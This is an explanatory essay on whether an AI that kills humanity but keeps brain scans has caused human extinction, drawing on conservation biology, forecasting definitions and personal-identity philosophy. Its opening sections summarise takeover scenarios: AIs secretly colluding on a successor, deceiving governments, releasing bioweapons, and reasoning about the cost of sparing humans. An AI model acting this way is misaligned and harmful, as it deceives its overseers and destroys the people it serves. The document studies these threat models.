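# Whether an archive of scanned minds means humanity escaped extinction

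## The scenario: human bodies gone, brain scans kept

Human extinction is one of the outcomes researchers fear from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the usual scenario, an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) gain effectively all power over the world against the wishes of humans, and then everyone dies. In some versions, the AI records the contents of people's brains and keeps the records after the people are dead. Whether that outcome is still extinction depends on what the AI does with the records, whether a person can survive as a copy, and what "extinction" means. People rarely have to define the word because in ordinary cases, such as the dodo, the answer is the same under every definition.

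*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that follows a fictional American AI company and its Chinese rival from 2025 onwards. In the "race" ending, one of two, neither side slows down, and the two countries' AIs secretly agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments accept as part of a peace deal. By mid-2030 the remaining humans are in the way of its factories, so Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and keep copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 the scans are stored in a memory bank beside the genomes of animals and plants, while the AI's machines spread through the solar system. A footnote to the sentence about the scans reads: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably."

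The story is presented as one of many possible futures. It is a useful example of the outcome even for a reader who finds its dates or plot unlikely.

A brain scan is a stored record of one person's brain, detailed enough to run that person's mind from it. An emulation, which many writers call an "upload", is a brain scan running as a program. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and possibly reviving humans, separates emulation from simulation. An emulation replicates the internal causal processes of the original, while a simulation only has to give the right outputs for given inputs, by any internal process. A chatbot that imitates a dead man's letters is at best a simulation of him. The archive is the collection of brain scans that the AI keeps after the scanned people's bodies have died.

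### Five cases

"The AI keeps brain scans" describes several quite different worlds. Five cases separate them.

| Case | Human bodies | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| No archive | All dead | Keeps nothing of anyone's mind |
| Sealed archive | All dead | Stores the scans and never runs them |
| Sampled archive | All dead | Sometimes runs some scans for its own purposes, then stops them |
| Hosted population | All dead | Runs the scans continuously in a simulated world that it controls |
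| Restored population | All dead for a period, then new ones | Makes new human bodies and gives them the minds in the archive |

The race ending of *AI 2027* could fit several rows, depending on what the AI does with the scans. If it studies them only as data, the archive stays sealed. If it runs them to study them, the archive is sampled. "Revival" would produce a restored population if the revived people get bodies and a hosted one if they don't. An archive can also change rows over time, so "never runs them" is a claim about the AI's entire future, which nobody could verify in the year of the takeover.

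In the story, the AI also breeds human-like beings that fit none of the five rows. They are related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, and they sit in offices and approve of the AI's work. None of them has a scanned person's mind. They may instead count as successors, meaning beings that descend from humanity or are made by it but are not biological humans.

### Why an AI would keep scans and no bodies

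An AI needs much less goodwill to keep brain scans than to keep people alive, and it could keep the scans with no goodwill at all. The AI in the race ending gets its goals indirectly from an earlier system, Agent-4, which is driven to do research, gain knowledge and resources, and preserve its own power. Agent-4 cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects. A system like that would still have enough reason to store scans of eight billion brains, because they are a large dataset that it could not collect again.

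Other motives involve someone caring about humans. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, argues that even a misaligned AI might have a very small motive to keep humans alive, either because its training left it caring slightly about them or because someone else would reward it for doing so. As the AI expands through space, it could meet aliens who want humans to exist, so it might keep human minds to sell to them. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do in return. For instance, humans in another branch of the quantum universe who kept control of their AI might use resources there to reward an AI that spared its humans here.

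Satisfying such motives would take few resources. Greenblatt estimates that sparing the Earth catastrophic environmental damage would probably take less than one billionth of the resources the AIs could ever reach. Keeping physical humans alive in some kind of shelter while the oceans boil would take less than that. Most of the loss would come from delaying the industrial expansion to work around living people, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Keeping humans only as uploads might take one trillionth, possibly less.

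A thousandfold saving looks like a good reason to keep scans and drop the bodies. But a billionth is already so little that an AI with any noticeable concern for humans would pay for the bodies as well. On cost alone, the archive outcome needs a motive worth more than about a trillionth of the AI's resources and less than the price of keeping physical humans alive, which is an oddly exact amount of concern. Other routes to the archive seem more believable:

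- Killing people may help the takeover succeed. Greenblatt doubts that a tiny motive would restrain an AI in that situation, but the same AI could still scan the dead afterwards. This is the order of events in *AI 2027*.
- The AI may be impatient. If a month's delay costs it more than a millionth of everything it values, living humans become expensive, and scans could remain affordable provided that scanning is quick.
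- Several AIs may be racing each other to expand, so that any one of them that stops to protect humans loses a substantial share of the resources.
- An AI that wants knowledge, or something to trade, may have no use for bodies.

Estimates of how likely these motives are remain guesswork, and they differ widely. Greenblatt, who describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, puts about 85% on the AI having some small motive to keep humans alive, and about 70% on such a motive existing and being enough. A reader who replied to the notes put at most 10–15% on the AI caring even a little, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. If the AI's goals did retain something about humans, this reader expected it would most likely run crude simulated people who praise its work around the clock. Such a world would be full of human-looking activity but might not include a single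 scanned person.

### How far off brain scanning is

Nobody can yet make a brain scan in the sense defined above, for any animal. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides the problem into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a working model with a body. No method has recorded the individual electrical pulses of even 90% of the neurons in any organism's brain. Mapping has gone better. The first wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and faster electron microscopes and AI reconstruction have since lowered the cost. Models built on such diagrams now reproduce specific worm behaviours and known circuit dynamics in the fruit fly. Simulations on large computing clusters approach the human brain in size but simplify its biophysics.

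In March 2026 a co-founder of the startup Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly, and the chief executive appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model covered over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and controlled a fly body in a physics simulator. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists were unimpressed. Eon had joined existing models of the fly's brain and body, and the brain model seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it was unclear how the brain was controlling the body. Carboncopies, a brain-emulation foundation, asked the field to agree on definitions and success criteria before anyone makes another such claim.

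For an archive of people, the more important gap is between a species and an individual. A model that feeds like a fly has captured instincts that all flies share, but an archive has to capture what one person's brain learned. The nearest thing to evidence on that comes from work on freezing animals, where the tissue itself survives, so nobody has to read out what it stores. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which worms kept learned behaviours after cryopreservation and revival. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment, no independent group has replicated it, and the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human.

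For larger brains, *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) provides expert opinion from a survey of 312 neuroscientists in autumn 2024. Respondents considered a laboratory animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions, with its structure fixed by chemicals and the brain then stored cold. Their median estimates were a 41% chance that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, and a 40% chance that an emulation reproducing the animal's long-term memory behaviour could in theory be built from it. The second estimate rose to 62% if recordings from the same animal's living brain cells were also available. On these estimates, an AI that recorded people's brain cells before killing them would have a better archive than one that scanned only corpses.

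Answers to the memory question, often summarized as "40%", clustered around 75% and around 10%, which suggests two camps more than shared moderate optimism. The median respondent gave even odds that the first worm emulation would exist by 2045, the first mouse emulation by 2065, and the first human emulation by about 2125.

Doctors are more doubtful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 US physicians to consider a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with brain structure intact down to the synapses. They asked how likely it was that the brain still held enough memory and personality for revival to be technologically possible, even in the distant future. The median answer was 25.5%. Separately, 47% called the idea of revival implausible and 27.9% called it plausible.

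These figures deserve some suspicion. Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied. Three people wrote the physician survey, and all of them work in cryonics, as Gizmodo noted in *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston admits that he wants brain preservation to work and asks sceptics to repeat the study.

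The surveys also concern careful preservation by people, and conditions in an AI takeover would be different. An AI capable of taking over the world would presumably do neuroscience much faster than the respondents expected humans to, so the 2125 date has little bearing on it. But brain tissue starts to break down once blood stops flowing, and better technology may not help if the information is already gone. If robots reached a body two days after death, there might be very little left to scan.

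### Two assumptions and two questions

The five cases take for granted what the surveys leave in doubt.

The scenario assumes that each scan holds everything needed to run the mind of the person scanned. Some evidence suggests a static record could be enough. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient later wakes without major damage to long-term memory or personality. Short-term memory probably depends on more fleeting states of the cells, which a scan might well miss. If scans turn out to be badly incomplete, an emulation is at best a new person who resembles the dead one, and a sealed archive is more like a library than a population in storage.

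They also assume that running emulations are conscious. *Biostasis* describes a disagreement about this. Some researchers think that reproducing the computations of the relevant brain components is enough for first-person experience, while others think that the physical parts must interact as they do in a biological brain, which might require special hardware. The neuroscientist survey did not include a question about whether an emulation would be conscious. If emulations are not conscious, nobody in the sampled archive or the hosted population experiences anything, and only the restored population, with its biological brains, is conscious.

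Even if both assumptions hold, it remains open what happened to the people the AI scanned and what happened to humanity. These two questions are easily confused. Theories of personal identity, which set out what makes someone the same person over time, disagree about the first, but answering it does not settle the second. Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died, and humanity still exists. Conversely, if a person can survive as a stored record, an AI could scan everyone into a sealed archive without anyone dying, yet no human would ever be awake again and no more children would be born.

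The footnote in *AI 2027* about only a few people having died concerns the first question. The last line of the same ending, in which Earth-born civilisation has a glorious future "but not with us", concerns the second. Greenblatt connects the two by counting extinction as the death of every human, and an upload as a death unless the person would, on reflection, accept being uploaded.

The scenario could be judged as extinction, disempowerment or survival. Extinction means that humanity has ended, whatever data about it remains. Disempowerment means that humans still exist but have lost control over their own future, which naturally describes a hosted population if its members are human at all. Survival means that humanity has carried on through the loss of its bodies, and it fits most easily where people get new ones. Disempowerment presupposes survival of some kind, so it rules out extinction.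 "Existential catastrophe", an event that destroys all or most of the value humanity's future could have had, is a judgement about value and can accompany any of the three. Only the case with no archive is close to undisputed. It is extinction, unless one counts the AI itself as humanity's successor and regards that as a continuation.

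## Extinction as the end of a living population

Biologists consider a species extinct when its last living member has died. By this definition, humanity is extinct if every human body is dead, even if the AI has stored scans of their minds. The definition applies to ferns and beetles as well as to people, so it does not depend on what happens to anyone's mind.

This appears to settle all five cases, with the restored population extinct at least until the AI makes new bodies. But conservationists don't classify every species that survives only in zoos or as frozen seeds as extinct. Someone who thinks an archive keeps humanity in existence could argue that scanned people should be treated the same way.

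### The Red List categories

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains the Red List, the main international register of species at risk. IUCN (2012) classes a taxon (a species or a smaller group such as a subspecies) as Extinct once there is "no reasonable doubt" that all its members are dead. The category Extinct in the Wild covers a taxon whose only known survivors are cultivated, captive, or established somewhere far from where it used to live.

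The words about doubt are there because people rarely see the last member of a species die. In IUCN's *Red List Guidelines*, the standard example of a mistake is the Cebu flowerpecker, a Philippine bird presumed extinct because people believed none of its forest was left. It was found again in 1992, after 86 years without a record, so it had never been extinct. The facts in the five cases are stipulated, so only the definition of extinction is in question.

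For calculations of future risk, IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) define extinction as a population size of zero. The count includes individuals that can't breed, so a species with one infertile survivor is not yet extinct. Modellers may set the threshold above zero when they can't trust their predictions for very small populations. A model that tracks only females, for instance, can count a species as extinct when one female remains.

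### Captivity and the hosted population

A species that is Extinct in the Wild still exists, so if a hosted population belongs in that category, humanity has survived. A hosted population resembles a captive one fairly closely, because its people live in a simulation that somebody else built and depend on its owner for everything. IUCN also interprets captivity broadly, counting free-roaming animals as Extinct in the Wild if the only remaining groups need intensive management of individual animals.

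The category "Extinct in the Wild" fits humans whom an AI keeps alive in a shelter better than it fits emulations. It describes who controls the living members of a species and where they live, so it applies only if some are still alive. An aquarium that holds the last few fish of a species keeps the species in existence. If the fish die and the aquarium runs emulations of their brains instead, an assessor would have to list the species as Extinct. Hosted emulations resemble zoo animals in their lack of power, but this bears on whether they are disempowered, not on whether the species is extinct.

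The restored population could fit the category exactly. New human bodies living under the AI's management would be captive members of the species, provided they belong to the same species as the people who died.

### Stored seeds, frozen embryos and brain scans

A better precedent for the sealed archive is the seed bank, where nothing is growing and the species may have no other living members. Until 2019, the IUCN classified a plant as Extinct in the Wild if its last specimens were in a botanic garden, but as Extinct if it survived only as stored seeds. Dalrymple and Abeli (2019) pointed out in *Ex situ seed banks and the IUCN Red List* that this was inconsistent. The IUCN already treated seeds in the soil as "immature individuals" that could keep a species going after every grown plant had died, but it did not give the same seeds that status when they were in a freezer.

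Some plants thought to be extinct have been regrown from stored seeds. IUCN declared *Diplotaxis siettiana* extinct in 1998, but a college in Madrid had stored its seeds, and conservationists used them to reintroduce the plant. Botanists gave up on *Bromus bromoideus* around 1930, but someone later found stored seeds by chance, and it now grows in cultivation. Dalrymple and Abeli counted eight species listed globally as extinct that would be reclassified as Extinct in the Wild because of stored seeds.

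That August, IUCN accepted the argument, as Dalrymple recounts in *Extinct, or ‘just’ extinct in the wild?* (2019). Plants and fungi that survive only as seeds or spores can now count as Extinct in the Wild if the storage is adequate and there are effective methods for growing them until they can reproduce and returning them to their habitat. Dalrymple expected assessors to have trouble deciding what storage is adequate and whether a return is feasible.

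An AI's archive could meet conditions of this kind. The storage would presumably be excellent, and the AI might well know how to make bodies and give them the stored minds. IUCN's conditions concern whether recovery is possible, not whether anyone intends it. So if a scan were like a seed, even an archive that the AI will never open could keep humanity from counting as extinct.

But a seed is a living organism at an early stage of its life. Given water and warmth, it germinates without anyone's help, and Dalrymple and Abeli rely on this when they argue that seeds are individuals. A brain scan does nothing until someone builds a machine to run it. IUCN also requires the seeds to be viable. If a freezer failure killed every seed, the collection would no longer qualify and the plant would be extinct, even though a laboratory could still read its complete DNA from the dead seeds. This suggests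 that conservationists extended the definition to cover dormant living things but not information.

They have been stricter with animals. The 2019 change covers only plants and fungi, although conservationists also freeze animal material. Ryder and Siriaroonrat (2025), co-chairs of IUCN's specialist group for this work, describe its mission in *2024-2025 Report of the Animal Biobanking for Conservation Specialist Group* as a global network for facilities that preserve viable animal cells and tissues. A frozen skin cell can be alive without being an animal, so a tube of them doesn't keep a species in existence.

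Embryos are a less clear case, and we may soon have to decide about them because of the northern white rhino. Only two of these animals are alive, both female, according to BioRescue, the international project trying to save the subspecies. Discover Magazine's *New Northern White Rhino Embryo Created as Only Two Females Remain* calls the subspecies "functionally extinct", meaning it can't recover without human help, but under IUCN's definition it is not extinct while either female is alive. Scientists have fertilized eggs from one of them, Fatu, with frozen sperm from dead males, and had made 39 embryos by early 2026. By April they had transferred six into southern white rhino surrogates without one lasting pregnancy, according to Space Daily's *Only two northern white rhinos are left* (2026). Six failures don't show that the method is hopeless, since in vitro fertilization in humans took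 more than 100 attempts before it worked, as the scientists note in Ekolist.cz's *Vědci vytvořili další embryo ohrožených nosorožců, mají dvě náhradní matky*.

If both females die before a calf is born, the remaining embryos will be in much the same position as the stored seeds. The rhino would probably be Extinct under the present wording. Somebody could still argue that an embryo is an immature individual, as Dalrymple and Abeli did for seeds, but nobody could argue that about a scan of Fatu's brain.

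A brain scan need not contain a genome. It has to record what makes one brain work differently from another, such as which cells connect and how strongly. The DNA sequence is nearly the same in every cell of the body, and an AI interested in minds could leave it out. In *AI 2027* the memory bank holds human genomes as well as scans, but an AI could keep either without the other, and so preserve individual people but not the species, or the reverse. An AI that killed every living human but kept the freezers of one fertility clinic running would have a better claim to have preserved *Homo sapiens* than one that scanned eight billion brains, though it would have preserved none of the people who had been alive.

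An AI that wanted to restore the species from storage would therefore also need a large archive of genetic material. *Ex situ collections and their potential for the restoration of extinct plants* warns that recovering lost genetic diversity from stored material alone is very difficult. If the archive held only a few dozen genomes, eight billion different minds would be placed in bodies with little genetic diversity, which would be a poor restoration of humanity.

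### Whether a species can come back

If no human organism of any kind is alive for a century, and the AI then makes new ones, do the new people belong to our species? This question does not arise for plants regrown from seeds.

In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out around the end of the last ice age. Its scientists had made 20 edits to the DNA of grey wolf cells, guided by ancient dire wolf DNA, and cloned the edited cells to produce three pups. IUCN's specialists on wild dogs replied that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies, meaning stand-ins that fill an extinct animal's place. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, had defended the name by arguing that an animal that looks like a dire wolf can count as one. She later described the pups as grey wolves with 20 edits.

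The critics mainly objected that so few edits leave a grey wolf almost entirely a grey wolf. An AI restoring humans would avoid this problem if it had copied complete genomes from living people. No test of anatomy or DNA could then tell the new humans from the old, and they could have had children together. The new people would therefore be human by the definition most biology students learn first, that a species is a group whose members can interbreed.

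In a 1978 paper, the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is a particular historical thing, like a family. An animal belongs to its species because of its place in a line of ancestors and descendants, whereas any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. Hull therefore held that an extinct species can't evolve again. If a creature exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved from some other stock, it would be a new species.

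In 2017, the philosophers Helena Siipi and Leonard Finkelman set out four possible descriptions of a "revived" species. The new animals might be copies that don't belong to the old species, or they might belong to it while the species itself stays extinct. They might bring the species back into existence. Or the species might never have been extinct, because the stored material was enough to keep it in existence.

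The strength of Hull's objection depends on how the AI makes the bodies. If it thaws frozen embryos, the objection is much weaker, because an unbroken chain of living cells connects the new people to the old, as stored seeds connected the reintroduced *Diplotaxis* to its ancestors. If it builds DNA from a file, the chain runs through something that was never alive. One could reply that the new DNA still descends from the old, since the file is a copy of a particular person's genome and reproduction also copies information.

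That reply may show that the new people are human, but it is a poor argument that humanity existed while it was only a file. If a file were enough, an extinct animal would stop being extinct once a laboratory sequenced the genome of a museum specimen, and nobody talks about extinction like that. It is more natural to say that humanity was extinct for a century and then existed again. Someone who follows Hull will say instead that a new species exactly like ours now exists. Both would agree about every body, birth and gene, so they disagree about what to call a species, and no discovery could settle that.

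The IUCN sensibly excludes reintroduced individuals from its count of mature individuals until they have produced viable offspring. By that standard, no one could call humanity's recovery a success until the restored people had children.

### Whether emulations could be members

The conclusion about the hosted population depends on emulations not being members of our species. Defenders of emulations may consider this prejudice against computers, since an emulation remembers a human childhood, speaks a human language and would believe that its species still exists. Membership in the species might require being an organism, being able to reproduce, or descending from other members.

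The inability to reproduce is the weakest reason for not counting emulations as human. Many living humans can't have children, and the two surviving northern white rhinos can't produce a calf naturally, but they all still count as members of their kind.

The best argument for counting emulations as members of the human species is descent. Each one exists because a particular human existed, and it resembles that person far more closely than any child resembles a parent. But a rhino is a rhino because it descends from other rhinos through reproduction. A scan copies one organ of an adult and does not make that adult a parent. A death mask also comes from a particular human face, so a defender who counts emulations but not masks has to add that an emulation thinks and feels as its original did. That is a good reason to treat emulations as people, but it does not show that they belong to the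 human species, since a conscious robot with no human past could also be a person.

Whether humanity has escaped extinction depends on whether a member of a species has to be an organism. In biology it does. An emulation has no cells and does not eat, and even a detailed simulation of its stomach digests no real food. Someone who thinks the archive preserves humanity can reasonably object that a species concept developed for organisms such as ferns should not decide who is human. But this amounts to choosing a different definition, perhaps one based on persons.

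The IUCN classes a species as Extinct once "the last individual has died". In the Red List, individuals are organisms, so *Homo sapiens* would be extinct even if people survived as emulations, because every human organism would be dead. This holds whether or not a person is something more than an organism. If Alice survives as an emulation, she still exists, but she may have stopped being a member of *Homo sapiens*, just as she earlier stopped being a child. Her survival implies the survival of the species only if a human person can never stop being biologically human. Without that assumption, the species is extinct under every theory of personal identity.

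### The fine print in forecasts

Forecasters need a rule for deciding who was right, so they have had to define extinction more explicitly than most writers on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 people as extinction. The median probability given for extinction by 2100 was about 6% among subject experts and 1% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).

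A biologist would say that 4,000 survivors in a bunker are not extinct. The threshold of 5,000 still makes sense, because predictions about such small groups are unreliable and their prospects are poor. The IUCN lets modellers set extinction thresholds above zero for the same reason. The 5,000 threshold was plainly chosen with wars and pandemics in mind. Applying it to an archive would only shift the dispute to whether emulations are "people". If they were, an AI could keep the population from falling below the threshold by running a single scan 5,000 times.

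Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a question on whether humans will go extinct before 2100. It defines humans as biological creatures that either descend from people alive around the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births from mothers, or could have viable offspring with such people. The definition explicitly excludes emulations and AIs. A forecaster who expects an AI to kill everyone and run their minds forever in a pleasant simulation should therefore answer that humans will go extinct.

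If the AI grew the restored population in tanks, they would fail the live-birth condition, which is close to Hull's idea of a lineage, but pass the interbreeding condition. Metaculus would count them as human because one condition is enough, and a forecaster would have to ask whether humans had "gone extinct" during the gap. A question with a single deadline can hide the gap, since a check in 2100 would find humans alive if the AI had already restored them.

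### Our species and its successors

Many people who worry about extinction care less about *Homo sapiens* than about whether anything worthwhile comes after it. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres calls it terminal extinction if our species dies out and final extinction if it also leaves no successors. Torres describes other kinds in a 2023 book on human extinction. Demographic extinction happens when the population reaches zero, even if humans later reappear. Phyletic extinction happens when our species gradually evolves into another. Normative extinction happens when our successors lack something that matters, such as consciousness.

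Torres introduced the terms partly as an accusation against technologists who say they oppose human extinction but count any posthuman descendants as "humanity", and so object only to final extinction. On their usage, our species could die out next year without human extinction having happened, and Torres thinks listeners don't realize this. The complaint is fair against anyone who leaves the wider meaning unstated. Others use that meaning openly and give reasons for it. Greaves (2023), for example, argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that replacement by equally intelligent and sentient successors need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

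After an AI takeover, though, it is hard to say whether humanity's extinction is final. Torres counts independent AI systems, as well as uploaded minds, among the things that might replace us, and the AI that killed everyone is a human creation that still exists. If it counts as a successor, the extinction is not final even without an archive, so storing or running brain scans makes no difference to that classification. The archive can matter only if the AI doesn't count, for example because successors must be conscious and the AI is not.

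| Case | Has our species ended? | Has it ended without successors, if the AI itself doesn't count? |
|---|---|---|
| No archive | Yes | Yes |
| Sealed archive | Yes | Yes, since no scan ever runs |
| Sampled archive | Yes | Yes, once the AI has stopped the last run |
| Hosted population | Yes | No |
| Restored population | Yes, during the gap; afterwards it depends on whether a broken lineage can resume | No |

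The sampled archive is hard to classify. Each time the AI starts a scan, there is a conscious being that came from humanity, and when the AI stops it, there may be none. A species usually can't die out and then have successors, but successors that someone else can switch on and off could come and go indefinitely. Whether the person who wakes is the one who died in the takeover is a separate question that biology can't answer.

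## Whether a scanned person survives: the verdicts of theories of personal identity

Suppose an AI's robots scan a woman called Alice, and the scanning kills her. The AI keeps her scan for ten years and then runs it. A woman wakes in a simulated garden, remembers the robots breaking down her door, and believes she is Alice. A week later the AI runs the same scan on a second machine, and another woman with the same memories wakes in a simulated kitchen. Neither woman knows about the other.

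In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) divides the question of survival into whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. He is fairly optimistic that it would be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes, so she never reports that anything is missing. If the finished silicon brain has no experiences, her consciousness either vanished when the surgeons swapped a single neuron or faded over many swaps while she kept insisting that she felt normal. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that a good enough emulation would be conscious too.

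This doesn't show that the garden woman is Alice. A perfect twin of Chalmers would be conscious in exactly the same way, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. The question is therefore about numerical identity (being one and the same thing), not resemblance. If the garden woman is Alice, then Alice survived what the robots did to her. Otherwise, they murdered Alice, and the AI later made somebody who falsely remembers being her.

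### Continuity of mind

The psychological theory holds that a person continues for as long as her mind does, and more philosophers accept it than any rival. Its modern history starts with John Locke in the seventeenth century. The philosopher Alex Byrne traces Locke's interest to his belief in a Christian afterlife and his suspicion of the idea that immaterial souls carry us there. Locke imagined a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, entering a cobbler's body, and thought everyone would see that the man was now the prince.

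Memory alone is a poor criterion of identity, because an old general might remember being a young officer who remembered being a boy, yet have forgotten being the boy. Modern versions of the memory theory therefore count a later person as Alice if her memories, beliefs, plans and character come from Alice's through a series of stages, each of which resembles the one before and is caused by it.

Mark Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) uses a thought experiment to defend the importance of the mind to personal identity. Aliens who can see the future warn you that within twelve hours a stroke will destroy much of your memory and intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can make a molecule-for-molecule replica of you with healthy arteries, provided that only one of the two bodies lives. Most people Walker asked would rather the replica lived. He then assumes that you are choosing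 selfishly and would rather live on after the stroke than die. He concludes that choosing the replica makes sense only if you expect to survive as the replica. Walker admits that this will not persuade some people who identify themselves with their bodies. They could reasonably answer that the people he asked were choosing the better life rather than their own.

On the psychological theory, the garden woman is Alice, at least during the week when she is the only emulation. During the ten years before that, no one exists who could be Alice, because the stored scan contains memories only in the sense that a diary does and so isn't a person. If the AI never runs the scan, no later person is ever Alice, and her life ended on the scanner.

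If the AI runs Alice's scan, a psychological theorist will probably think the delay doesn't matter. Chalmers treats running an old scan as ordinary uploading with a time lag, and writes that an optimist would compare it to waking from a long coma. But unlike a coma patient, Alice has no living brain in the meantime, only a file. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argue that material things can't go out of existence and come back. If so, the ten-year gap alone would keep Alice from surviving.

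### Two emulations at once

Then the AI starts the woman in the kitchen. She stands in exactly the same relation to Alice as the garden woman does, so if that relation makes one of them Alice, it makes both of them Alice. The garden woman and the kitchen woman would then be the same person. But they are plainly two people, since one is looking at roses while the other boils a kettle, and the AI could delete either and leave the other running. The simple psychological theory therefore leads to a contradiction.

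The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, thinks that this problem remains even if the AI only ever runs one copy. The AI does the same thing to Alice's data each time, so if the procedure can't move her into a computer when performed twice, it is hard to see how it could when performed once.

Chalmers gives a similar argument against survival by uploading, using a scanner that does no harm. Suppose the scanner had left Alice alive and the AI had run her emulation while she watched. It's natural to say that the biological woman, who has Alice's house and friends, is Alice, and that the emulation is a copy. But if the emulation isn't Alice when the original lives, it's hard to see why killing the original would turn the emulation into her. An optimist has to reject one of these two steps.

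The most common repair to the psychological theory is a clause against branching, under which a later person is Alice if her mind continues Alice's and nobody else's does. This removes the contradiction but has odd results. The garden woman is Alice for a week, and then Alice stops existing because a machine elsewhere starts running a second upload, though nothing in the garden changes. A scan that does no physical harm could end her existence in the same way, since running the copy would produce two continuers. Olson points out that Martians might be scanning him now and building a copy, in which case he would cease to exist mid-sentence and a new person with false memories would finish it. He finds this hard to take seriously. The clause also doesn't explain why a second upload, which has no effect on the first, should make any difference to Alice, except that the theory would otherwise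 contradict itself.

The sampled archive is a problem for the non-branching clause even if the AI never runs two copies at once. Suppose it runs the garden emulation of Alice for a week, deletes her, and then starts the kitchen emulation from the original scan. The kitchen woman remembers nothing of the garden. Each continues Alice's mind, but neither continues the other's. A psychological theorist could say that Alice has lost a week to amnesia, as ordinary people sometimes do. That description fails if the AI starts the kitchen emulation a minute before it deletes the garden one, and it would be strange if Alice's survival depended on that minute. The problem disappears if the AI saves the garden woman's final state and resumes from there, because she then has one life with pauses. So whether people in the sampled archive survive may depend on whether the AI saves each emulation's final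 state.

#### Comparing the candidates

In a 1981 book, Robert Nozick proposed that a later person is you if that person continues you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. His example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Suppose three members go on meeting in Istanbul and hear that the others are dead. They can reasonably say that they are the Vienna Circle. If they later discover that nine members have been meeting in America all along, then their group was only an offshoot.

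Nozick's closest-continuer theory lets an optimist about uploading accept both of the natural judgements in Chalmers's argument. If Alice survives the scan, she is her own closest continuer and the emulation is a copy. If the scan kills her, the emulation has no rival and can be Alice. Chalmers notes the drawback that whether you survive can depend on facts about somebody else. Two emulations started together from one scan tie, and Walker observes that Nozick's theory gives no way to choose between them. In a tie, neither is Alice. The garden woman's extra week might break the tie, but it could count for her, because she woke first, or against her, because she has changed more.

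#### Allowing a person to branch

Other philosophers hold that Alice is both women. Michael Cerullo calls his version psychological branching identity. On his view, consciousness continues wherever the psychological structure does, so Alice's continues in both the garden and the kitchen, and would also continue in a living original. An article published by Carboncopies defends the same view for people who are awake during a harmless scan. It argues that such a person's single stream of consciousness divides, whereas many readers assume that it stays in her own head while a new one begins in the computer.

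Branching identity avoids the conclusion that Alice dies because of a machine she has never heard of. But its supporters still need to explain how one person can be two people who could meet and disagree. William Bauer, replying to Cerullo, concluded that the view lacks sufficient justification and handles branching no better than Derek Parfit's earlier account, which does not rely on it.

David Lewis preserved the logic of identity more neatly. On his account a person is made of stages spread out over time, as a road is made of stretches. Just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, two people shared Alice's body and all her thoughts until the copies diverged. Since there were two people all along, nobody becomes two people. Olson thinks this sort of view may be the best defence of uploading, but it makes survival suspiciously easy. If any stages can form a whole, one whole consists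 of Olson until midnight and his laptop from then on. Whether someone survives then depends on which wholes we choose to call people. The view also implies that the number of people lying on the scanner depends on how many copies the AI will one day run.

### The view that we are organisms

Olson thinks the problem of branching arises from a mistake about what kind of thing Alice is. When she looks in a mirror, she sees an animal. It has her size, weight and brain, so presumably it can think. If Alice were something other than the animal, two beings would be thinking her thoughts, and she could never know which of them she was. Olson's simpler explanation is that she is the animal.

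An organism is a material thing, and a material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once. Olson argues that you can't send a person by telegraph any more than you can send a shoe. Scanning may leave the animal unharmed or destroy it, but does not turn it into information. The result would be the same if people were brains instead of whole organisms, as some philosophers think, since a brain can't become a file. On this view Alice died on the scanner, and anything the AI does with her scan, including giving it a new human body, happens to somebody else.

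Olson also has an example that closely resembles the archive. The British Wittgenstein Society obtains a scan of Wittgenstein's brain made shortly before his death in 1951. Its members want to question a replica about his work without bringing back the man himself, because they think he has suffered enough. The Austrian society has the same scan and wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract tourists. But both societies would load the same data into the same kind of computer, so it is unclear what the Austrians should do differently. If that procedure brings Wittgenstein back, nobody can make a mere replica of him, yet there is surely a difference between a man and a replica.

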